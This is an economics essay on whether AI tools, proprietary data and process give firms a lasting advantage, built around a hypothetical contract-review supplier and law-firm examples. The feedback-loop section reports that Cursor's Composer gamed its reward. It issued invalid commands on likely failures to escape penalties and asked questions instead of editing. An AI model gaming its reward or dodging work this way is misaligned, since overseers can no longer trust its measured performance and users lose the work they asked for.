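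Keeping such a position is expensive. If spending on new versions grows by 0.5 to 1 log points a year while existing versions lose value at 3.2 log points a year, only 14% to 24% of the spending adds to the total value of the developer's versions. The rest replaces value lost to competitors. Know-how keeps its value much longer, but no developer publishes how it splits its budget between know-how and new versions, so outsiders can't tell how much of AI companies' investment has lasting value.

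Marlow has the same two kinds of asset on a smaller scale. The instructions it has tuned to one supplier's model may be useless with the next, but its written standards for each type of clause will still apply.

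## What happens when all competitors use the same AI tools

Marlow's customers can benefit from AI without building any. A law firm can subscribe to the best contract-review tool on the day it comes out, and so can every other law firm in the city. Any lead a firm gains by using the tool therefore lasts only until its rivals subscribe, whereas the company selling it stays ahead until competitors can match its capability.

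### A worked example

Suppose a law firm checks standard contracts for $100 each. Each check costs the firm $80, mostly in lawyers' time, leaving a profit of $20. The firm then buys an AI tool that cuts the cost to $60. Its rivals still spend $80 and won't charge much less than $100, so the market price stays the same and the firm's profit rises to $40 per check.

Then the rivals buy the tool too. One drops its price to $95 to win clients, another drops to $90, and prices keep falling until every firm is earning $20 again.

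| | Cost of a check | Price | Earned per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every firm, before AI | $80 | $100 | $20 |
| First adopter, during its lead | $60 | $100 | $40 |
| Rivals, during that lead | $80 | $100 | $20 |
| Adopters, once everyone has the tool | $60 | $80 | $20 |
| A firm that still works the old way | $80 | $80 | $0 |

At 1,000 checks a week, a 26-week lead is worth

($40 − $20) × 1,000 × 26 = $520,000

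After that, the firm earns what it earned before it had AI, and its clients keep the saving of $20,000 a week. A firm that never buys the tool loses its whole profit, so every firm needs it to survive.

### When an early adopter keeps more or less

The $520,000 figure depends on strong competition. The example assumes that many firms sell nearly the same service, that clients will switch firms to save a few dollars, and that all the rivals adopt the tool on the same day.

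A firm without rivals does much better. Suppose it is the only one in town and sells 50 fewer checks a week for every dollar it adds to the price. When each check costs $80, its best price is $100, at which it sells 1,000 checks and makes a profit of $20,000 a week. When the cost drops to $60, its best price is $90, at which it sells 1,500 checks and makes $45,000 a week, and it keeps that gain indefinitely. Even a monopolist passes on some of the saving, in this case half.

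Rivals usually adopt one by one, which changes the timing of the leader's gains more than their total. If the price fell evenly from $100 to $80 over a year, the lead would still be worth $520,000.

The first adopter has to pay its set-up costs out of that sum. If training its lawyers and connecting the tool to its files costs $300,000, it keeps $220,000. Its rivals eventually pay for set-up too, but they only regain their old margin.

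The effect on profit also depends on how a firm charges. Many law firms bill by the hour, so fewer hours immediately mean a smaller bill. If a firm adds 25% to its costs, it charges $100 for a check that costs $80 and only $75 for one that costs $60, so its profit on each check falls from $20 to $15. It would need to do about a third more checks to earn the same total profit. Such a firm gains from AI only if it changes how it charges or uses the spare hours to take on more clients.

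The AI supplier could also take the gain. If only one company sold the tool, it could charge law firms almost $20 a check. But developers of closed models often match each other within weeks, so a supplier can rarely charge that much for long.

### How much innovators keep

In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), the economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators kept about 2.2% of the total value of technological advances in American business outside farming between 1948 and 2001, and that nearly all the rest went to consumers. He estimated that innovators captured about 7% of the gains at first, and that this share shrank by about a fifth each year.

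The result is similar for the law firms. Suppose there are five, each doing 1,000 checks a week. Over ten years the tool saves about $50 million, and the first adopter's $520,000 is 1% of that.

The match is partly a coincidence, because changing the number of firms or years would change the 1%. Nordhaus also studied innovators, whereas the law firm only bought someone else's invention. His figure is an average that includes both drug companies with strong patents and firms whose ideas competitors copied within months. It is still a useful starting point for anyone who expects AI to make its users much more profitable, because in the past most of the money went to customers.

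### Why a shared technology stops being an advantage

Strategy scholars reached the same conclusion by asking what can give a firm a lasting advantage. Jay Barney, in *Firm resources and sustained competitive advantage*, assumed that firms own different resources and that these differences can last. *Development of the resource based view of the firm* (Lockett and colleagues, 2009) lists the four conditions Barney set in 1991: a resource must be valuable, rare, hard to imitate, and hard to replace with something else.

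A law firm's AI subscription meets only one of these conditions for long. It is valuable because it saves $20 a check, but it is rare only while the lead lasts. Rivals can buy it instead of imitating it, and if Marlow refused to sell to them, they could use another company's model.

The business writer Nicholas Carr made a historical version of this argument about ordinary computing in *IT Doesn't Matter* (2003). He distinguished proprietary technologies, such as a drug patent, which one company can keep to itself, from infrastructural ones, such as railways and electric power, which are worth far more when everyone shares them. Carr argued that what makes a resource strategic "is not ubiquity but scarcity," and that computing was infrastructural.

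Carr accepted that infrastructure can give some firms an early advantage. When electricity was scarce, between about 1880 and the early twentieth century, the largest American maker of nuts and bolts put its factory near the hydroelectric plant at Niagara Falls. Most manufacturers used electricity to turn the same pulleys and gears that steam had turned, but a few understood it better and replaced the gears with a motor on each machine. These advantages ended as the grid spread and every new factory came with power outlets throughout the building. American utilities had 468 central power stations in 1889 and 4,364 in 1917.

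Software may spread good practice even faster. Carr pointed out that a company buying a standard application also buys a standard way of working. If forty law firms subscribe to Marlow's clause standards, for example, all forty get the same checklist, including any good ideas Marlow picked up from one of them.

Prices suggest that an advantage from AI should not last as long as one from computing did. By Carr's figures, the price of processing power fell from $480 per million instructions per second in 1978 to $4 in 1995, or about 25% a year. Estimates of the price decline for a given AI capability range from 40% to more than 70% a year.

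Carr advised companies to spend less on computing, let impatient rivals pay for the experiments, and worry more about failures than about missed opportunities. In the law firm example, waiting makes sense only if it saves more than the $520,000 that being first would bring in. A firm should probably wait if it expects a short lead and high set-up costs, but it has little reason to wait if it can start using the tool next week for a monthly fee.

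Barney has since applied the theory to AI with the computer scientist David Wingate and Barclay Burns, of Utah Valley University. In *Why AI Will Not Provide Sustainable Competitive Advantage* (2025), they grant that AI is valuable but argue that no company will have it to itself or be able to stop others from copying it. They consider the usual reasons a company might expect to stay ahead (more capital, better algorithms, better engineers, its own data) and argue that each is weakening.

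Their main example is a group of start-ups selling cheap AI therapists. All build on similar models, so their therapists perform about equally well. One may lead for a while because it wrote a better prompt or tested more carefully. They expect the eventual winner to be whichever company finds patients in a way the others can't, such as through referrals or partnerships. They call this leftover difference between firms "residual heterogeneity".

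Wingate and colleagues expect the difference between firms to come from human creativity, because AI is good at recombining what it has seen and poor at going beyond it. This is the weakest part of their article, because that description of AI was already out of date by July 2025, when two general models reached the gold-medal standard on new problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. But their conclusion doesn't depend on it. If a model becomes more creative than a firm's own staff, the firm's rivals can use that model too.

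### Replies to the argument

Computer companies were furious with Carr in 2003, and his collection of their reactions is still a good guide to the counterarguments. Intel's chief executive objected that computing is critical to competitiveness. Carr agreed, but replied that something can be essential to competing without helping one company beat another. Likewise, the law firm in the last row of the table needs the tool to survive, but the tool doesn't give it an advantage over its rivals.

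Others said that advantage comes from how a company uses its computers. The trade paper Computerworld credited "processes, skills and execution", and a Microsoft executive remarked that owning golf clubs did not make him Tiger Woods. Carr readily accepted this, since it attributes the advantage to the player's skill. strategy+business' *Does Nick Carr Matter?* called his later book on the subject "flawed — but right". Costa, Aparício and Aparício (2026), in *Democratizing Generative AI for Sustainable Competitive Advantage*, make the same argument about AI, saying that firms will differ in how widely and how well their employees use it. They offer a framework and six propositions but no data. Whether such skills are hard to copy depends on how firms reorganise their work, which a later section covers.

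A stronger objection is that a firm can turn a short lead into a lasting advantage. McKinsey's *From AI table stakes to AI advantage* argues that a firm can do this by reinvesting its early gains in better models, wider distribution or acquisitions. McKinsey sells advice on how to do this, but evidence from the 1980s supports the idea, since managers surveyed by Levin and colleagues found head starts useful even in industries where copying was quick.

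Suppose the law firm spends its whole $520,000 on winning 520 new clients, each of whom sends one contract a month. At the normal $20 margin, they earn the firm about $125,000 a year, so they have to stay for more than four years before it recovers its money. The strategy fails if clients shop around every year.

A firm can also repeatedly be the first to adopt new tools. If a new cost-cutting tool appears every year and one firm always adopts it six months before its competitors, that firm earns extra margin for half of every year, and its accounts look like those of a firm with a lasting advantage. Its success comes from its habit of adopting quickly rather than from any single tool.

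AI can increase the value of an advantage that a firm already has. Barney and Reeves think that AI is more likely to remove an advantage than to create one, but that it may amplify an advantage that rivals can't use AI to reproduce. Suppose that banks trust one law firm enough to pay it $10 more per check than they pay its competitors, and that the competitors can't gain this trust by using AI. At 1,000 checks a week, the trust is worth $10,000 a week. If an AI tool available to every firm lets the same lawyers handle 3,000 checks, and the banks have that much work to give, the trust is worth $30,000 a week.

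### How many businesses use AI

All of this assumes that rivals adopt quickly, but official surveys show that many have not. The US Census Bureau sends a survey to about 200,000 businesses every two weeks, asking whether they used AI in any part of the business in the last two weeks. The share of American businesses with employees that said yes rose from 17.3% in early November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

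The Census Bureau has changed its question about AI use twice. The older question covered only AI used to produce goods or services, and the share of businesses saying yes rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025, according to *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026). A broader question then raised the figure to about 18% almost overnight, though businesses had not changed what they were doing. In October 2026, the Bureau replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" to comply with an executive order, according to *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026). The new wording seems to have made little difference so far, with 25.0% saying yes in the survey that ended on 1 November.

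European figures vary more. The share of EU firms using AI rose from 13.5% in 2024 to 20% in 2025, according to Eurostat data reported in Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025). Finland is well ahead, at 55% in 2026, according to Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026). A European Commission survey, reported in The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026), asked smaller and mid-sized companies about AI together with software that helps managers schedule and monitor staff, which probably raised its adoption figure.

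| Survey | Businesses covered | Date | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Census Bureau | All with employees | November 2025 | 17.3% |
| US Census Bureau | All with employees | Early October 2026 | 24.6% |
| US Census Bureau | 1 to 4 staff | Twelve weeks to October 2026 | 23.3% |
| US Census Bureau | 250 or more staff | Twelve weeks to October 2026 | 40.7% |
| Eurostat | EU, 10 or more staff | 2025 | 20% |
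| Statistics Finland | All surveyed | Spring 2026 | 55% |
| Statistics Finland | 100 or more staff | Spring 2026 | 83% |
| European Commission | EU, small and mid-sized | October 2026 | 42% |

If American adoption kept rising at the same pace, half of businesses would be using AI in about three years. This is only a rough guide, because adoption rarely follows a straight line, but it suggests that the law firm's lead may last far longer than 26 weeks. As long as clients still need firms that work the old way, those firms' costs keep prices high. A two-year lead would be worth about $2.1 million instead of $520,000.

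National averages can also understate AI use among a firm's own rivals. In May 2026, 39.7% of businesses in the information sector and 33.9% in finance and insurance used AI, compared with around 14% of retailers, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). National averages also count a two-person shop the same as a bank. Another Census Bureau study, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), found that 18% of firms used AI around the end of 2025, but those firms had 32% of employees. Staff may also use AI without their employer's involvement. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 41% of individuals in a separate survey used generative AI for work in November 2025.

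However, firms can use AI without cutting costs. Most of the users in the European Commission's survey called their use limited and experimental. A firm whose staff occasionally draft emails with an AI assistant counts as an adopter in these surveys, but that use doesn't reduce the advantage of a rival that has cut the cost of a contract check by a quarter.

Slow adoption may also be a bad sign for early users. If a tool saved $20 on every $80 of cost, rivals would have a strong reason to buy it quickly. Many have not bought one, perhaps because the savings are smaller than in the example or take a lot of work to get.

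### Whether firms that use AI do better

*The effects of AI on Europe's productivity* (Colajanni, 2026) found that European labour productivity from 2021 to 2025 was higher where more businesses had adopted AI. The link was strongest for image recognition and process automation. Colajanni wrote the study for Eurochambres, an association of chambers of commerce that runs programmes to help companies adopt AI.

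Such comparisons can mislead because better firms may be more likely to buy AI. Suppose 50 good firms produce $120 an hour per worker and 50 others produce $100. Suppose also that AI has no effect, and that 40 of the good firms adopt it but only 20 of the others do.

| | Good firms | Other firms | Average output per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use AI | 40 | 20 | $113 |
| Don't use AI | 10 | 30 | $105 |

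Firms that use AI can look more productive than others even if AI did nothing for them, because the firms that adopt it may already have been more productive. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that younger and more productive firms were more likely to use AI.

Colajanni used a fixed-effects regression, which removes differences between firms that stay the same over time. This accounts for the good firms in the table, which were already good before AI arrived, but not for other changes that happen when a firm adopts AI. If a company hires a capable new boss who buys AI and also closes a loss-making factory, the regression can still attribute the resulting gains to AI.

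In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, 69% of firms used AI, but nine in ten executives said it had made no difference to productivity or employment at their firm over the past three years. Most executives used AI regularly, but the average executive used it for only an hour and a half a week. Similarly, Tabarrok reports Census Bureau figures showing that 95.7% of businesses saw no effect on their number of employees over six months. The rest split almost evenly between increases and decreases.

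The executives expect AI to raise productivity more over the next three years, by an average of 1.4%. If that cut the cost of a contract check by 1.4%, the saving would be about $1.10 rather than $20, and a 26-week lead would be worth about $29,000. An average like this includes firms that barely use AI, so a firm that rebuilt its work around the tool could do much better.

Forecasts of this kind have a mixed record. TechInformed describes a July 2026 paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis that compared businesses' expectations with what happened. In 2023, businesses expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14%. By late 2025, their predictions were close to the actual figures. But the reasons early adopters gave for using AI did not consistently match what later happened in their industries.

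Even a perfect study could find no benefit from AI when there was one. Once all five law firms have the tool, each makes a profit of $20 a check, as before. A researcher who compares their profits will see no difference between firms and no improvement over time, although the cost of the work has fallen by a quarter. Measuring productivity in dollars of sales has the same problem, because the price has fallen too. To find the gain, the researcher would have to look at what clients pay.

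### Similar tools, similar work

When competitors use the same model, their work may become more alike as well as cheaper. In the University of Utah's *Don't look to AI for a competitive advantage*, Barney asks an AI system for seven new toothbrush ideas and says his list is the same as everyone else's. This is only an illustration, but experiments also suggest that work becomes more alike.

In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (2024), Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser asked about 300 people to write a very short story. Some worked alone, some could see one idea from GPT-4, and some could see up to five. Other participants, who did not know which stories had help, rated the AI-assisted ones as more creative and better written, and the least creative writers improved the most. But the stories written with AI ideas were more similar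 to one another than those written without them.

Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues found a similar result for business tasks in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), a study of 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Consultants who used GPT-4 came up with better ideas for a new product, but their ideas varied much less.

This matters most where being different is part of what the client is buying. Suppose that a company asks five advertising agencies for a slogan, and that each has a one-in-five chance of producing one it loves. If the agencies think independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

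1 − 0.8^5 = 67%

If all five agencies use the same model and return the same slogan, the client's chance of getting a good one is only 20%. Even if the model raised each agency's chance to 30%, the client would be worse off than with five different ideas. The agencies would suffer too, because a client choosing between identical slogans has no reason to pay more than the lowest price.

When law firms use the same AI tool to review contracts, similar output is a sign that the tool is reliable, because two lawyers who review the same agreement ought to find the same risky clauses. But it also leaves the firms with little besides price and service to compete on.

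The experiments probably overstate how alike real firms will become. Participants used the same model on the same task with little or no material of their own, whereas companies can choose among several models and give them private information. Prompts can also make the output more varied. *Prompting Diverse Ideas* (Meincke, Mollick and Terwiesch, 2024) found that telling GPT-4 to work through the task in steps produced ideas almost as varied as those from groups of people. An agency could adopt this method in an afternoon, but so could its competitors.

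## Whether proprietary data protects a firm

A firm that rents the same model as its rivals can still give it information they don't have. Marlow has thousands of contracts that its lawyers have marked, and its customers correct its flags every day. People use "data advantage" to mean several different things, some of which are much easier for a rival to get than others.

One kind of proprietary data is a stock of records a firm has already collected and can train on, such as Marlow's marked contracts. A rival doesn't need the same documents, only ones that teach a model the same things. It could license them or hire people to make them. Specially trained law students marked the contracts in ContractEval, so a well-funded competitor could probably build a similar set within months. Mercatus Center's *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?* argues that training data is not currently a barrier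 to entry because developers can readily get it, free or for a fee. In *Is knowledge power?*, the economists Hagiu and Wright give the example of VAAK, a Tokyo start-up that trained software to spot shoplifters on 100,000 hours of surveillance video. They doubt that the video protects VAAK, because other start-ups can get similar footage.

A firm may also have current information that a model must look up, because the model's parameters hold only what was in its training data and not, for example, this morning's court ruling or share price. Taboga points out that this takes an index of current material, a way of ranking it, and machines that can search it while the user waits. If the facts are public, a rival can build or rent all this. If they are private, such as the terms a bank accepted in last week's negotiations, the rival needs permission from whoever holds them, however good its model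 is. But the holder is often the customer, so Marlow may have no more right to the bank's terms than its competitors do.

The third kind is feedback, the record of what users accepted, changed or complained about. Taboga argues that rivals can't buy this data or easily reproduce it, because a provider collects it as a by-product of serving customers. A rival needs users of its own, or enough money to buy a company that has them. In this way, xAI got Cursor's records of how programmers work.

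Radsch (2026) makes a similar division in *Layered Data Layered Power* and argues that market power comes increasingly from controlling how future data are produced and who can use them, rather than from the size of an existing collection. If so, the Mercatus Center's argument may be correct about records but leave out the more durable advantage.

### How the feedback loop works

The hope is that use produces corrections, corrections improve the product, and the better product attracts more use. Cursor's Tab feature, which predicts a programmer's next edit, is a clear example. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe how Cursor trains it:

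1. A programmer types, and the model decides whether to show a suggestion. It handles more than 400 million such requests a day.
2. The programmer accepts the suggestion by pressing the Tab key, or ignores it.
3. The training software turns that choice into a reward. In a simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0.
4. Cursor adjusts the model to earn more reward, releases it to users, and collects their reactions to the new version. Each round takes an hour and a half to two hours.

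If a suggestion has a chance *p* of being accepted, the expected reward for showing it is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model learns to stay silent unless it has at least a one-in-four chance of being right. The model that came out of this process made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is 1.01, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before, and the gain was in fewer interruptions. If the acceptance rate had started at 30%, for example, rejected suggestions would have fallen from 70 to about 49 for every 100 that the old model showed.

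Cursor later applied the method to Composer, its coding agent, and could release a new version as often as every five hours. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that users in a controlled test kept 2.28% more of the agent's edits and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. These gains are modest for a product with so much data, but a company that can repeat them may end up well ahead.

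The loop can also reward the wrong behavior. Cursor at first threw out any example in which Composer gave an invalid command, so Composer learned to avoid the penalty for failure by giving invalid commands on tasks it would probably fail. It also learned to ask the user questions instead of making risky edits, since it could not lose points for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the model was editing less and less, and changed the reward.

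A small firm has much less data to learn from than Cursor does. If forty law firms each check 50 contracts a week and react to 20 flags per contract, Marlow gets 40,000 reactions a week. Cursor uses billions of tokens of interactions for each round of Composer's training because the signal is noisy. Marlow would probably do better to have a lawyer read the rejected flags and rewrite the standards for those clauses.

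Better products do not always attract many more users, either. Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, paid Google users $10 to try Microsoft's search engine, Bing, for two weeks. For some of them, a browser extension reversed the order of Bing's results. These users rated Bing's quality lower, but its share among them was only 3.4 percentage points lower, though the true effect could be anywhere from nothing to about nine points. If visibly worse results drive so few people away, the small improvements from extra data may not attract many.

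### Hagiu and Wright's model

Even a loop that works may not protect the firm that is ahead. Hagiu and Wright (2020), in *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage*, imagine an incumbent and an entrant that compete for the same customers period after period. A customer values each firm's product at

s + f(N)

where s is what the product is worth without any learning, N is the number of periods in which the firm has already served customers, and f(N) is what it has learned from them. Learning eventually reaches a maximum. Either firm can sell below cost for a while to get more data.

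What decides the contest is the value of each firm's learning over the whole future, assuming that it wins every period:

L = (1 − δ) × [f(N) + δf(N+1) + δ²f(N+2) + ...]

Here δ (delta) is the value today of a dollar received next period, so L is an average that gives nearer periods more weight. The entrant wins if its s + L is at least as large as the incumbent's.

Suppose Marlow has learned all it can, which makes its product worth $10 more per customer each quarter. An entrant starts with no data and gains $2 of learning each quarter until it also reaches $10. If δ is 0.9, Marlow's L is $10 and the entrant's is $7.37, so Marlow's real advantage is $2.63. An entrant whose basic product is worth $3 more will win, even though its whole product is worth $7 less in the first quarter. To do so, it has to start with a very low price and earn the money back later.

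| Entrant | Learning today | Learning at its peak | L | Extra basic value it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learns $2 a quarter | $0 | $10 | $7.37 | $2.63 |
| Learns $3 a quarter | $0 | $15 | $11.06 | none |
| Learns $2 a quarter, δ = 0.5 | $0 | $10 | $1.94 | $8.06 |

The entrant in the second row gets more out of the same data, perhaps because it has a better training method, and wins even though its basic product is no better. In the third row, both firms care much less about the future, so data protects Marlow well because early losses are not worth bearing for later profits.

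A newer general model would raise the entrant's s. Marlow can cancel that gain by adopting the same model, provided its data still work with the new model. The entrant also has less reason to sell below cost if it expects to receive Marlow's data, for instance because a regulator plans to force Marlow to share them. Hagiu and Wright show that such a rule can leave customers worse off.

The model leaves out some ways a real entrant could catch up. For example, it assumes that the entrant can't copy improvements by looking at them. Hagiu and Wright note in their article on data and competitive advantage that rivals can easily copy a visible software feature but not the way a call centre assigns and trains its staff.

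### Learning from one customer or from all of them

All of Marlow's customers benefit when it learns that an odd phrase means a contract renews automatically. Hagiu and Wright call this across-user learning. When Marlow learns that one law firm's clients always accept 60 days' notice, only that firm benefits, which they call within-user learning.

In the model, the condition for winning is the same with across-user and within-user learning, but the winner's profit differs. Under its formulas, if the entrant in the table's first row has a basic product equal to Marlow's, Marlow's future profits are worth $100 per customer with across-user learning and about $26 with within-user learning.

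The difference comes from the customer's bargaining position. With across-user learning, one law firm's choice hardly affects how good the entrant's product will be, so Marlow can charge the full $10 premium every quarter. With within-user learning, the entrant learns nothing about a firm while that firm stays with Marlow. A firm that thinks ahead will realise that staying makes it more dependent on Marlow, and will want a lower price in return. If customers don't think ahead, Marlow earns the full $100 in this case too.

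Within-user learning also gives Marlow no advantage with a law firm that has never used it. Hagiu and Wright think a firm is safest when it has both within-user and across-user learning, because what it learns from all its customers attracts new ones, and what it learns about each customer makes it harder for that customer to leave.

### Why ten times the data may not help much

The value of extra data usually falls as a firm collects more. Suppose that a contract tool's error rate is proportional to

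data^(−0.3)

Then a rival with a tenth of Marlow's data makes about twice as many errors (10^0.3 ≈ 2). If Marlow gets 10% of clauses wrong and the rival 20%, the rival makes 100 more mistakes per 1,000 clauses, which any law firm would notice. If the rates are 1% and 2%, the rival makes ten more, and a firm whose lawyers read every contract anyway might reasonably choose the cheaper tool.

Under the same formula, Marlow would need more than 2,000 times as much data to cut its error rate from 10% to 1%. Few firms can achieve that reduction by collecting more of the same kind of data.

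How much the last few errors matter depends on the job. Hagiu and Wright discuss Mobileye, which makes systems that warn drivers of a collision. Going from 90% accuracy to 99%, and then to 99.99%, takes far more driving data than reaching 90% did, but the improvement is extremely valuable because a mistake can kill someone. A smart thermostat learns a household's habits quickly, which Hagiu and Wright say is why Nest, the first company to make one, now has strong competitors. Marlow's product is probably closer to the thermostat while lawyers check its work, and closer to Mobileye if clients start signing contracts that no lawyer has read.

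Bajari, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Big Data on Firm Performance*, found diminishing returns to data in Amazon's sales forecasts. A retailer can get more data by selling more products or by selling each product for longer. In theory, part of the forecast error should shrink with the square root of either number, so four times the data would halve that part. Amazon's forecasts did improve as it collected a longer history for each product, but adding more products made almost no difference. This suggests that a smaller shop that had sold the same item for as long might forecast its sales nearly as well.

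Search engines are a harder test, because regulators have long suspected that Google's data keep rivals out. Allcott and colleagues used Bing's internal records to see how often people clicked on a result after typing a query that Bing had not seen before. This rate rose by the same small amount with each doubling of the number of queries Bing had handled. They estimate that having all of Google's click data would raise Bing's rate from 23.5% to 24.8%, with little effect on its market share. They call this part of their work more speculative than the rest because it depends on strong assumptions.

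### Products that have improved with private data

Language models now let firms learn from much messier records, such as conversations. Intercom sells Fin, an AI agent that answers customers' questions for other companies. Fin's main model came from OpenAI and later Anthropic until 2026, when Intercom replaced it with Apex, which it had trained on its own customer-service data. Intercom's *Announcing Fin Apex* reports that the share of issues Fin resolved for one large gaming company rose overnight from 68% to 75%.

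That comparison is with Claude Sonnet 4, already an old model. VentureBeat gives Intercom's results against newer ones. Apex resolved 73.1% of issues, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 each resolved 71.1%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 resolved 69.6%. Apex's lead over the best rival was therefore two points rather than seven. Even so, at 2 million conversations a week, two points means 40,000 fewer for humans to handle.

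Intercom estimated that it had at least a year's head start, because competitors were only beginning to hire people who could train such models. Later results, all reported by the company that sells Fin, give some support to the idea that the lead can last through a new generation of general models. A related model for complicated requests resolved 15% more issues than Claude Sonnet 5, the best general model the company tested. Apex 2.0 resolved 8.6% more than the first version, but it had a stronger base model as well as new data, so outsiders can't tell how much the data contributed.

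GitHub, which Microsoft owns, has similar evidence from its coding assistant, Copilot. GitHub found that programmers accepted more suggestions in several programming languages after it trained its models on interactions with Microsoft employees, though it did not publish the size of the gain.

Cursor's private data helped its model get close to the frontier but not past it. On Cursor's own benchmark, Composer 2.5 scored 63.2% against 64.8% for Claude Opus 4.7, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. In a separate comparison of coding agents, Cursor's agent cost $0.44 per task with a fast version of Composer 2.5, while Claude Code cost $4.14 with Opus 4.7 at its highest setting. A specialist with good feedback may therefore gain more from cheaper service than from better answers.

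### When a customer's learning protects its supplier

Marlow also learns how to use its supplier's model, such as which clauses the model tends to misread and which instructions correct those errors. This experience can protect the supplier more than Marlow. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies a developer that must decide how much to charge and how open to be, meaning how much to publish to help firms adapt its model.

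In the first of two periods, the developer sets its fee and its openness, η (eta), and a firm like Marlow puts an amount of work, Q, into adapting the model. In the second period, a rival developer arrives with a low fee. Marlow's experience makes it cheaper to keep adapting the old model, and a number k measures how strong this effect is. But openness makes the rival's model cheaper to adopt, because Marlow can reuse published tools and settings with it. If both developers then charge the same, Marlow stays only if

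k × Q ≥ η

Xu and colleagues illustrate this with a case in which k is 0.03 and the developer's maximum openness is 0.55. If the developer is fully open and charges the high fee, Marlow does 12.4 units of work. Its experience is worth 0.03 × 12.4 = 0.37, which is less than 0.55, so it leaves. Their formulas give the developer three sensible strategies, with the following revenue.

| Strategy | Fee | Openness | First period | Second period | Total |
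|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest: earn now and let the customer leave | 2.0 | 0.55 | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| Defend: keep the fee high and publish less | 2.0 | 0.32 | 21 | 15 | 36 |
| Dominate: cut the fee so that the customer learns more | 0.8 | 0.38 | 10 | 16 | 26 |

The developer's best strategy here is to defend. If experience mattered less, it would harvest, and if experience mattered much more, its best strategy could be to dominate. As experience matters more, a developer can therefore become less open at first and more open later.

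In this economic model, a law that forces every developer to be fully open can lead customers to do less with an AI model, even though the AI model is easier to adapt. A developer that would have charged a low fee to build up its customers' experience raises the fee because it can no longer keep those customers. Xu and colleagues call this an "openness trap" and find that it can disappear if customers can apply their experience to another AI model.

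Marlow can reduce its dependence by keeping what it learns in forms that work with any model, such as a set of test contracts. But the theory has a large gap because it assumes the two developers' models are equally capable. In practice, a rival's newer model may be so much better that Marlow would switch and relearn everything.

### Substitutes for private data

A rival without users can sometimes make its own training data. Cursor trains Composer mainly in simulated coding environments, which Jackson and colleagues say has worked very well. They still want data from real users because they find a computer much easier to simulate than the person using it. A competitor to Marlow could have a model write 10,000 contracts with risky clauses in known places. Training on those contracts would teach its product to find the clauses, but not which correct flags busy lawyers consider a waste of time.

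Better general models can make private data unnecessary. Speech-recognition programs such as Nuance's Dragon once had to learn each user's voice and became more accurate the longer that person used them. Researchers then used large collections of recordings to train systems that worked for almost anyone, and many companies could offer dictation or automatic meeting notes. For a similar reason, BloombergGPT's private financial text gave it little protection from GPT-4. Intercom's Fin has better results because the company can train a newer base model on the same records, but it has to pay for that training each time.

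A rival can also copy a product by distillation, which means training its own model on the product's outputs. This might give it much of what Marlow has learned without any of the corrections behind it. Taboga argues that how long a data advantage lasts depends largely on how well distillation works. But the rival would have to keep copying, because it would not have the customers whose corrections produce the next improvement.

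Customers may refuse to let a firm learn from their data. Since April 2026 GitHub has trained on interactions with individual Copilot users unless they opt out, but it excludes its business and enterprise customers. Fin's makers exclude companies with a US health-privacy agreement, those whose data they host in the EU or Australia, and any that had already opted out. Law firms, with their duty of confidentiality, would probably insist on similar terms. These refusals do less harm than they seem to, because additional data brings diminishing returns. If clients with 60% of Marlow's data refused, its error rate would be about a third higher by the formula above, or 2.6% instead of 2%.

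Marlow has more to lose from customers who take their data elsewhere. A law firm already owns its contracts and can give them to anyone. If it could also export its history of corrections to a rival's product, the rival would start with the full $10 of learning about that firm instead of nothing, and Marlow would lose its $2.63 advantage. Marlow should therefore expect careful customers to ask who owns the corrections before they sign.

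## Process and judgment as sources of advantage

Two law firms can subscribe to Marlow's software on the same day and get very different results. At the first, associates upload each contract, look at the flags, and then read the whole document as they always have. The second firm runs routine agreements through the software as soon as they arrive. A paralegal handles every clause that the firm's written positions cover, and a lawyer sees only the rest. Its clients pay a fixed fee, so saving hours doesn't lower the bill.

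The second firm's advantage comes partly from its process, meaning how it arranges work around the tool, and partly from its judgment about what to aim for, which output to trust and how serious a mistake would be. For example, somebody had to decide which clauses a paralegal could safely handle. Competitors don't get either by subscribing to the same tool, so both could outlast a lead in the technology.

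### Why a way of working is slow to copy

The second firm's changes work only in combination. If a rival hands contracts to paralegals without written positions, the paralegals will keep asking the lawyers. If it copies everything except the fixed fee, it will do the work faster and earn less. Michael Porter, in *What Is Strategy?* (1996), argued that linked activities are much harder to copy than single ones, because a rival has to get all of them right. If it has an 80% chance of matching each of ten practices, and the chances are independent, its chance of matching all ten is

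0.8^10 = 11%

A rival that fails to copy a process can try again, but how fast it learns depends on whether it can see which change went wrong. Ten yes-or-no choices can combine in 1,024 ways. Ten tests are enough if each choice has its own visible effect, but if the gain appears only when all ten are right, a rival trying combinations at random without repeats will need about 500 attempts on average. Most real processes probably fall somewhere in between.

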